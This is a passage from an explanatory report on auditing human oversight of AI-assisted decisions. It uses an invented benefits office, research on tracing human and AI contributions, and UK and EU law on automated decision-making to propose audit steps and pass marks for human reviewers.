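It is less clear why these participants approved so much more than people who had written no rules. The most cautious may have written "never" rules, which would keep their refusals out of the answers to prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the group let through 60% of all overreach even counting the actions its rules blocked. Writing a rule may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment didn't test this, and the conditions differed in several other ways. Participants also had no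 real money or data at stake.

The replay method used for thresholds also works for rules. Both actions in the simulation that read private information were overreach, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category and two chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never", they would have blocked another 36 overreach actions without blocking any necessary ones. The share of overreach blocked would have risen from 40% to 54%, still below the 60% that people achieved by judging every action. An auditor can repeat this replay for each alternative rule that people considered, but should count "ask" as a postponed decision, because a person who writes four "ask" rules still has every decision to make.

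### Options and framing

A system can influence a decision without recommending anything, by leaving out some options or presenting the same facts differently. Ferreira and Cermeño León tested the effect of presentation in the Peruvian experiment. The program calculated a suggested completion date for every case but displayed it only for a randomly selected group. The date was not binding and did not change the case, the law or the analyst's duties. The share of cases finished by the end of the year was about 4 percentage points higher when the date was displayed, with a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

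Among cases on the same analyst's list, the gain from dates was 5.3 points when managers had assigned the cases and 0.5 points when the program had. This difference is well within chance, so it is only weak evidence that dates work better alongside human assignment. Analysts may also have achieved the gain by putting off undated cases, without finishing more cases in total. If so, the program's dates changed which firms faced a decision that year, even though everyone involved would have said that the analyst chose her own order of work.

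The dates came from a scheduling program, so we can't infer from their effect how strongly people respond to options or wording that a language model writes. An office can measure the effect of options in its own system by randomising which ones it shows. Suppose reviewers can pay a claim, refuse it, pay part of it or ask the claimant for more documents, and the AI offers a menu of suggested outcomes with a box for anything else. The office leaves "ask for more documents" off the menu for a random half of claims. If reviewers choose it for 30% of claims when it is on the menu and write it in for 8% when it isn't, then whoever decides what goes on the menu determines the outcome of at least 22% of claims. The override rate would not detect this, because the menu contains no recommendation to override.

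The office can randomise wording in the same way. An AI summary might truthfully say that the same claimant "missed the deadline by nine days" or "applied five days after leaving hospital". If reviewers accept 40% of late claims with the first wording and 65% with the second, the choice of wording changes at least a quarter of those decisions. The office should also check which cases change. The second wording has supplied relevant information if it mainly helps people who had a good reason for being late. If it helps everyone equally, including people whose hospital stay had nothing to do with the delay, it has probably just made reviewers more sympathetic.

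### Tracing goals through a conversation

Experiments like these need a fixed set of options, which a conversation with a chatbot rarely has. A person may begin with a vague request, see a draft, and discover what she wants by reacting to it. In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built CoTrace, a tool to work out who contributed what to the goals of such a conversation. They define a goal as a desired outcome, such as a travel itinerary, plus a set of requirements. Each requirement is the smallest condition that someone could check with a yes or no, such as "include a rest stop after lunch".

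Language models carry out the analysis in four steps. They split each message into separate actions and label each action as shaping the goal, carrying it out, or neither. They then list the requirements and record who created, revised or deleted each one. Next, they look back through the conversation for earlier actions that influenced each requirement. An action has a direct influence if it states or changes the requirement, and an indirect one if it only prompts someone to think of it. Finally, CoTrace gives each influence a score of up to 5 and adds up the scores for the person and the AI:

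contribution of speaker *p* to requirement *r* = sum of the influence scores of *p*'s actions on *r*

Suppose a manager and an AI assistant are drafting a checklist for benefit claims. The assistant's first draft mentions missing payslips. The manager reads it and adds a requirement that reviewers give claimants 30 days to send them. Her message gets a direct score of 5. If the assistant's draft gets an indirect score of 2, her contribution to this requirement is 5/7, or 71%, and the assistant's is 29%. These percentages depend on the scoring scale. If a direct statement scored 3 instead of 5, her contribution would be 60%.

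Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations with commercial chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. People did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, depending on the task, while the AI did nearly all the work of carrying them out. The AI rarely set the overall objective, but it contributed more to the smaller tasks within that objective, and most to individual requirements. In data analysis, assistants eventually created more requirements than users did. Many of the assistants' requirements were technical details that users seldom specify, such as checks on whether a result is correct.

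A person can therefore direct a project and still leave many of its practical choices to the AI. In the benefits office, a manager might ask for "a fair checklist for late claims" and receive one that defines lateness as 14 days. She set the goal, but the 14-day limit matters more to a claimant who applied on day 15. Averaging over all the requirements would hide this, because a heading style would count as much as a deadline. An auditor would need to identify the requirements that affect outcomes and trace those.

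The AI also shaped some requirements that users stated themselves. One of the researchers sorted 30 user-created requirements by what had prompted them. In 18, the user was reacting to something the assistant had supplied, such as a draft, a plan or background information. The researchers had also seen users pick from a list of options the assistant offered, but none of the 30 clearly came about that way. The sample is small, and five of the requirements were too unclear to classify, but it suggests that a first draft can steer people as much as a list of options does.

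The way a conversation is set up affects how many requirements come from the assistant. In simulations where language models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant created 31% of requirements under ordinary instructions and 70% when the simulated user could be vague about what it wanted. In a separate comparison, assistants created 43% of requirements when they had to send a message before each use of a tool, and 25% when they could act without one. Real users may behave differently from simulated ones. CoTrace also counts only requirements that someone puts into words, so it misses the choices an assistant makes silently while it works.

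### How far to trust the traces

One of the researchers checked samples of CoTrace's output and judged 97% of the goals, 92% of the requirements and 95% of the influence labels correct. These checks covered only what the tool found, not the requirements or influences it missed, so the true error rate could be higher. Six of the nine mistakes in the influence labels credited the wrong party, which is the kind of mistake that matters most here.

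Kim and colleagues also added random errors to the tool's output and found that their main conclusions nearly always held, even with errors in 30% of the labels. Random errors tend to cancel out, so a judge that consistently favours one party would distort the results more. The choice of judge clearly matters. GPT-5.2, the main judge, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77%. The larger alternatives agreed with GPT-5.2 much more closely. An auditor should run at least two judges and treat the general pattern as more reliable than any exact percentage.

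Ten participants planned trips with an AI and mostly agreed with the tool's analysis of their conversations, rating the accuracy of each part above 4 out of 5 on average. After seeing the analysis, they lowered their rating of how much of the work they had carried out themselves by 1.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have been correcting a false impression, or just moving towards the numbers they had been shown. One participant objected that the tool gave no credit for the mental work of choosing among the assistant's ideas. This is a serious gap in a measure of human influence, because someone who considers ten suggestions and rejects nine has made many decisions, even if they typed very little.

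### The human share of a generated text

Another way to measure a person's contribution is to ignore the steps of the conversation and compare her input with the finished text. The entropy measure from *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* does this. If *x* is the person's input and *y* is the text, then

human contribution = *I*(*x*, *y*) / *I*(*y*), where *I*(*x*, *y*) = *I*(*y*) − *I*(*y* | *x*)

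*I*(*y*) is the information in the text *y*, calculated as the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model would produce the text without the input *x*. *I*(*y* | *x*) is the same quantity when the model has the input.

The researchers tested the measure on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents, with 2,000 of each. They had language models polish the original text or write a new one from a summary, a title, or a subject of a few words (which they didn't use for poems). The scores fell in that order, as they should if people who supply less information contribute less. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of texts, and in 96% of them agreed with the measure about which text had the larger human contribution. But the researchers had left out pairs with scores less than 0.1 apart, and most of the disagreements were among the closest pairs that remained. The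 measure is therefore better at telling a polished text from one generated from a title than at ranking two texts with similar human contributions.

Its scores also fell when the researchers asked for longer texts from the same titles. If a title accounts for 40 bits, it makes up 20% of a 200-bit article but only 10% of a 400-bit one, although the person typed the same words both times. Someone who generates 20 drafts and picks the best also gets no more credit than someone who takes the first. The researchers therefore urge caution in copyright cases, where editing and selecting can count as creative work.

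They also offer a version for texts whose prompts nobody kept. It estimates the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text, assuming that a model can predict its own writing fairly well. For Llama-3, they attribute up to 0.55 units of surprise per token (a word or part of one) to the model, so if a text averages 1.1 units, the person must have supplied at least half of the information. Because this is only a minimum, a low score can't show that the person contributed little. She could have written every word of a predictable letter herself.

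For anyone tracing influence, the most important limitation is that the formula treats everything in the prompt as human input. The researchers' own test shows this, because GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that stood in for human input. Using them was a reasonable shortcut for checking whether the scores fell as the input shrank. In practice, if a policy officer asks one chatbot for an outline and pastes it into another, the outline counts as her contribution.

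### Goals that came from earlier advice

Every measure in this section has the same problem. The human choices involved may depend on earlier AI advice, and that advice may depend on still earlier human choices. Suppose the manager lowered the threshold to 0.65 because an AI assistant had suggested it in a report the month before. The replay attributes 475 changed decisions to her, but if she would have kept 0.70 without the report, those changes also depended on the assistant. She may have asked for the report only because another AI tool had listed fraud as the office's most urgent problem, and that list may have reflected targets that people set years ago.

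An auditor can follow this chain one step at a time, but each step needs its own estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Suppose she thinks there is a 40–80% chance that the manager would have kept the old threshold without the report. The report then accounts for 190 to 380 changed decisions on average. If she also thinks there is a 25–75% chance that nobody would have requested the report without the list of problems, the list accounts for 48 to 285. The top of the range is twice the bottom after one step and six times the bottom after two. A third step with similar uncertainty would leave her with almost no idea of the size of the effect.

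Experiments can replace some of these guesses. An office with 200 team leaders who each write rules for their own cases can show AI suggestions to a random half before they write their rules, then compare the results. It can't do this for a threshold that one manager sets once a year. For choices like that, the auditor has to rely on records, such as drafts written before anyone consulted the AI or a note of what the manager intended beforehand.

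Conversation records also miss AI influence that occurred earlier or elsewhere. CoTrace examines one conversation at a time and counts only goals stated in it. A user who brings in an idea that the AI suggested yesterday appears to have thought of it herself. Linking the two conversations would correct that error, but it would not reveal the AI's role in an idea she got from a colleague who had asked a chatbot, or in a habit she formed over years of using one. Any measure of this kind treats unrecorded influence as the person's own by default, so it will tend to overstate human influence, and more so as people use AI for more of their work.

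Earlier advice can influence a decision without removing the person's own influence on it. People have always taken goals from teachers, colleagues and managers, and we still regard the resulting decisions as theirs if they understood and accepted the reasons. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that tracing contributions can't settle whether they did. A trace may show that a criticism in a peer review came from an AI, but not whether the reviewer understood the criticism and can defend it, which is what Ye means by owning a judgment. The reviewer may have checked the criticism and agreed with it, or passed it on without being able to assess it.

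Ye suggests that institutions pick out the judgments that matter most and require someone to be able to explain and endorse each one, answer challenges to it, and correct it if it proves wrong. An auditor can then trace the threshold back to the manager and ask why a wrong denial should count for less than twice as much as a wrong grant, without having to find out where the idea first came from. Ye proposes this as a matter of principle and has not tested it. The manager could, however, repeat an explanation from the assistant's report. The auditor would learn more by giving the manager some claims that the report didn't discuss and asking which of them the new threshold gets wrong.

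## Designing an audit and setting a standard

An office that wants to prove that people make its decisions has to show regulators that human involvement meets the legal standard, and show claimants that someone would have noticed a mistake. Most legal texts describe the standard without specifying how to measure whether people would notice mistakes.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) lists three exceptions, for contracts, legal obligations and consent, and notes that safeguards apply even then. It gives no test of how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated.

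The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software suspended or deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings. The Dutch regulator found that these decisions were fully automated, so it didn't have to decide how much human review would have been enough. Uber has appealed.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. An auditor can measure how often banks' decisions agree with the scores, but this agreement rate doesn't show how many of those loans the banks would have refused without them.

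Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. The article sets no catch rate or override rate that would show that someone has these abilities. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems that assess eligibility for public benefits.

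In the UK, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making*. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, lists what the person involved should do:

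- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria in every decision. Spot-checking isn't enough, because it leaves some people's cases without review. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because it happens before anyone decides a real case. Organisations should also keep a record of how the person was involved. An auditor can still test a sample of the reviews, such as one in 50, because a person will have reviewed every case.

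Other guidance is more specific about what to measure. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the ICO's earlier view that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they assessed its output. Their decisions might then count as solely automated. A brochure from ADGM, the financial centre in Abu Dhabi, recommends analysing how often reviewers accept or reject the output, and why. But agreement rates and reviewers' reasons don't show whether the reviewers were right to agree.

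The UK standard may become firmer. The ICO's draft will inform a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The code was not yet in place in November 2026, when Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) appeared.

Organisations' own accounts of their oversight won't fill the gap in the meantime. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. Most of the employers the ICO looked at that used automated recruitment tools believed their managers made the decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions in practice.

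### An audit in six steps

In a larger version of the invented office, ten reviewers decide 100,000 claims a year. At ten minutes a claim, this takes them about 16,700 hours. The other working times here are also assumptions, chosen to show which steps take the most time.

The auditor starts with the system's error rate, because most later results are hard to interpret without it. Two experts independently decide the same 400 randomly chosen claims without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's decision. If each expert spends half an hour per claim, this takes 400 hours in total. If 10% of the recommendations prove wrong, the margin of error is about three percentage points. The result can rule out the defence that reviewers approve everything because the system makes no mistakes, but it can't rule out that the mistakes were impossible to spot from the file.

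Next, an analyst reads the log, which takes perhaps 40 hours. Impossibly short review times can show that reviewers didn't consider each claim individually, and an override rate clearly below the AI's error rate shows that they don't catch every error. The two experts should also check 100 randomly chosen overrides, which takes another 100 hours. On claims with only two possible answers, reviewers improve accuracy only if more than half their overrides are right, so this check can rule out an improvement before anyone plants an error.

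Reviewers then record their own answers on a random 500 claims before they see the recommendation. If this adds five minutes to each claim, it takes about 42 hours in total. Suppose their first answers match the recommendation 80% of the time and their final answers match it 97% of the time. The office can no longer fully explain its high agreement rate by saying that reviewers reach the same answers as the system on their own, but it still doesn't know whether they were right to switch.

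The fourth step is to plant 200 errors, along with 200 correct recommendations on similar claims. No earlier step can reliably distinguish careful approval from rubber-stamping. If the reviewers catch none of the 200 errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is almost certainly below 2%. Writing plausible explanations for the errors might take 50 hours, and reviewing all 400 claims takes 67 hours.

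Randomisation needs the most legal care. If software already distributes the claims, assigning them to reviewers at random takes almost no extra work, and it rules out harder claims as an excuse for a reviewer's poor results. Hiding the recommendation on 500 live claims might add another 42 hours, because reviewers work more slowly without it. Those claimants still get a human decision, but the office should take legal advice before treating similar people differently. It should reverse recommendations only on closed or invented claims. The claims with hidden recommendations also help to check the third step. If reviewers' first answers match the system much less often than their decisions on these claims do, they probably aren't taking the first answers seriously.

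Finally, anyone who changes a threshold, a menu of options or the wording of a summary should record the change, the alternatives considered and any AI advice behind it. Recording 20 changes a year, at an hour each, takes 20 hours, and the scores also need to be stored. An auditor can use these records to test any claim that the reviewers alone determined the outcomes. The records also show who should answer for the rule applied to an individual decision, though under the ICO's draft they can't establish meaningful involvement in that decision.

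The whole audit takes about 760 hours, two-thirds of which is expert checking. The total is less than 5% of the time reviewers spend on claims. An office may be able to stop early. For example, if its doctors sign denials in 1.2 seconds without opening the file, as ProPublica reported of Cigna, an elaborate experiment would add little.

### What each measure can separate

The table shows the results for the four invented reviewers. Its last column compares C with a careful reviewer whose queue happens to contain only correct recommendations, so both approve everything. The figures for planted errors assume that reviewers treat those errors like the system's own mistakes.

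| Measure | A | B | C | D | Separates A from B? | Separates C from a careful reviewer who agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | No | No |
| Override rate | 6% | 6% | 0% | 26% | No | No |
| Human share (entropy) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.83 | No | No |
| Final accuracy | 94.0% | 85.2% | 90.0% | 80.0% | Yes | No |
| Corrective override rate | 50% | 6% | 0% | 80% | Yes | No |
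| Share of overrides that were right | 83% | 10% | No overrides | 31% | Yes | No |
| Information added | 0.15 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.10 bits | Yes | No |
| Planted errors caught | 50% | 6% | 0% | 80% | Yes | Yes |
| Gap in grant rate between random "grant" and "deny" recommendations | 49 points | 88 points | 100 points | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Human share with random recommendations | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

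The three measures that need only a log can't separate A from B. Only the measures in the last three rows separate C from the careful reviewer, because they use recommendations that the auditor has deliberately made wrong. First judgments can also help, because C would first disagree with some recommendations and then switch to the system's answer, unless C's own answers were as accurate as the system's.

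An auditor should consider the results on planted errors together with the share of overrides that were right. Only A does well on both, although D would rank first on planted errors alone.

### How an audit can fail

Once managers act on a measure, reviewers have a reason to change the number without changing how they work. Suppose a manager learns that 10% of recommendations are wrong and orders everyone to override 10%. C, who reads nothing, overrides 100 claims at random, which corrects 10 errors and creates 90, so accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. C's override rate now equals the error rate, and C's human share rises from 0 to 0.47. The quota can also make A less accurate. If she can't tell which of her 940 approvals are wrong and overrides 40 more at random, she corrects about two errors and creates 38. Her accuracy falls from 94.0% to 90.4%, which removes nearly all of her improvement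 over the AI's 90%.

Reviewers who recognise planted errors can also pass an audit without checking anything else. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on using AI to write, defend and test software, gives one way to detect this, which is to divide a checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on independently planted ones. If reviewers miss 50% of the system's errors and 20% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2.5.

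For Ghanem, a ratio above 1 means that the checker and the system tend to fail on the same cases. In an office, it could also mean that reviewers recognise the tests, or that the auditor planted errors that were too easy. We can't tell from the ratio which explanation is right, but each is a reason to distrust the catch rate. The ratio will also be imprecise, because the random sample of 400 claims should contain only about 40 genuine errors, which gives the 50% a margin of error of about 15 points.

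Averages can hide people who receive no review at all. In the ICO's recruitment case study, a manager examines candidates whom the software rates "green" but barely glances at those it rates "red" before rejecting them. Suppose she rejects 30 of 100 green candidates and all 400 red ones. Her override rate is 6% overall, the same as Reviewer A's, but 0% for the red candidates, who have the most to lose from an error. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, even though the manager clicks to complete each one. Averages across staff can mislead in the same way. If nine reviewers catch 60% of planted errors and the tenth catches none, the office average is 54%, even though one claimant in ten depends on a reviewer who checks nothing.

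Attention may also fade between audits. If reviewers catch 60% of errors during an announced month of testing and 20% in the other eleven months, their average for the year is about 23%. Ghanem cites earlier research in which experts became less vigilant when automation was consistently reliable and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. Spreading the 200 planted errors over the year should therefore give a more accurate figure than planting them all in March, and may keep reviewers more alert. With 50 errors a quarter, the office would notice a fall from 60% to 20% but could easily miss a fall to 50%.

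### A published set of indicators

Ghanem's article, from July 2026, also proposes seven conditions for effective human review, each with an indicator:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on planted errors when working unaided |
| Time | Typical review time against the time available; length of the queue |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records |
| Judgment before verdict | Share of decisions with a first answer on record; disagreement rate |
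| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted errors over time; override rate against the system's error rate |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Power to halt the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

This is a better starting point than the legal texts because an office can count most of the indicators. It covers the means of review as well as the results, so an office that fails on vigilance can check whether a long queue or missing evidence is the cause. Ghanem also advises organisations to keep their test cases confidential and replace them regularly.

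The list's main omission is a measure of mistaken overrides. Reviewer D would do well on it because he catches 80% of errors and his override rate of 26% is far above the system's error rate, but it would not show that he overrides 180 correct recommendations. An office using the list should add the share of correct recommendations that each reviewer rejects.

An operator who never overrides a system with a known error rate above zero may still be reviewing its recommendations, so Ghanem's claim that such an operator "is not reviewing" also goes too far. If a system is wrong in one case out of 100 on average, a perfect reviewer has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors in her first 100 cases. Other errors may be impossible to detect from the file. The inference is safe only after the operator has handled many cases with detectable errors and overridden none.

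The article is a conceptual proposal with no new experiment. It concerns software security, where a test can often show whether code works, but decisions on disability benefit claims can't be checked that way. Ghanem leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds, and acknowledges that this makes adoption easier but comparison harder.

### Whether a pass mark can be defended

A fixed override rate is a poor pass mark. Requiring 10% would be too low for a system that is wrong in 20% of cases and far too high for one that is wrong in 1%. A fixed catch rate is a better standard, but the share of errors that reviewers catch depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants, as it did in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with programmers.

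Pass marks are easier to defend if they compare reviewers with a relevant alternative. At a minimum, a reviewer should reject planted errors more often than correct recommendations on similar claims, by more than chance would explain. B and C fail this test however accurate the system is, because neither is more likely to object when a recommendation is wrong. A more demanding pass mark requires a reviewer's overrides to prevent more harm than they cause. If all mistakes are equally bad, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right, so A passes and D fails.

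When some mistakes are worse than others, the second mark depends on whether the recommendation is to deny or to grant. Suppose a wrong denial is five times as bad as a wrong grant. Overriding a recommended denial prevents five points of harm if the reviewer is right and causes one if he is wrong, so he has to be right more than one time in six. D is right 31% of the time and passes. Overriding a recommended grant prevents one point of harm if the reviewer is right and causes five if he is wrong, so he has to be right more than five times in six. A is right exactly five times in six and only breaks even. An office has to decide how bad each mistake is before it can set this mark, and it should make that decision before it sees the results.

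Neither mark is a legal test. D considers every claim himself and has the authority to change the outcome, so with suitable training he would probably meet the ICO's draft criteria, even though the system alone would make fewer wrong decisions. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and D fails by that standard. A regulator could reasonably insist on the minimum mark as evidence that human involvement is more than a formality. Whether it should also insist on better decisions depends on why the law requires a person to be involved.

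Pass marks are also unreliable for individuals. If each reviewer faces 20 planted errors and has to catch at least ten to pass, someone whose true catch rate is 60% has a 13% chance of failing, and someone whose true rate is 40% has a 24% chance of passing. A low score is a good reason to retest a reviewer, but not to discipline her.

### When a reviewer cannot improve on the system

If repeated tests show that a reviewer makes decisions worse, the office should first check how well he decides without recommendations. If he decides well alone, he may only need to record his own answer before seeing the recommendation. If not, he needs training or better files.

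If that doesn't work, the office can narrow D's role so that it still uses his judgment but doesn't give him the final decision in every case. It could count his disagreements only when the recommendation is a denial, or send them to a specialist for a second look.

The office could also accept that its decisions are automated and follow the rules for automated decisions. The ICO lets employers either make human involvement meaningful for every candidate or provide the legal safeguards, which include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. A benefits office has less freedom, because many claims contain health information. Under the ICO's draft, an automated decision based on such data requires the person's explicit consent, or a contract or legal authority combined with a substantial public interest condition. In the EU, the office would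 need one of Article 22's exceptions.

Appeals are a weak replacement for a good reviewer. Cigna expected 5% of people to appeal a denial. If the same share of the invented office's 50 wrongly denied claimants appealed and all of them won, appeals would correct two or three errors. Reviewer A corrects 25 of the 50, though reviewer C corrects none.

Ghanem predicts that when there are many decisions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking someone to approve each one, but hasn't tested this. In the larger office, experts who were always right could check a random 10% of claims in 5,000 hours, less than a third of the time the ten reviewers now spend. They would catch 10% of the errors, compared with 6% for B and 50% for A. The other 90% of decisions would be solely automated, so the office would still need the legal safeguards for them.

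An office may have good reasons to keep a reviewer who doesn't improve accuracy, such as to allow for mercy or to let claimants be heard by a person. It should then give the reviewer the time and authority to do that, and stop presenting the reviewer as a check on the system's errors. If nobody can catch those errors and the office can't justify them to the people they harm, it should stop using the system for those decisions.
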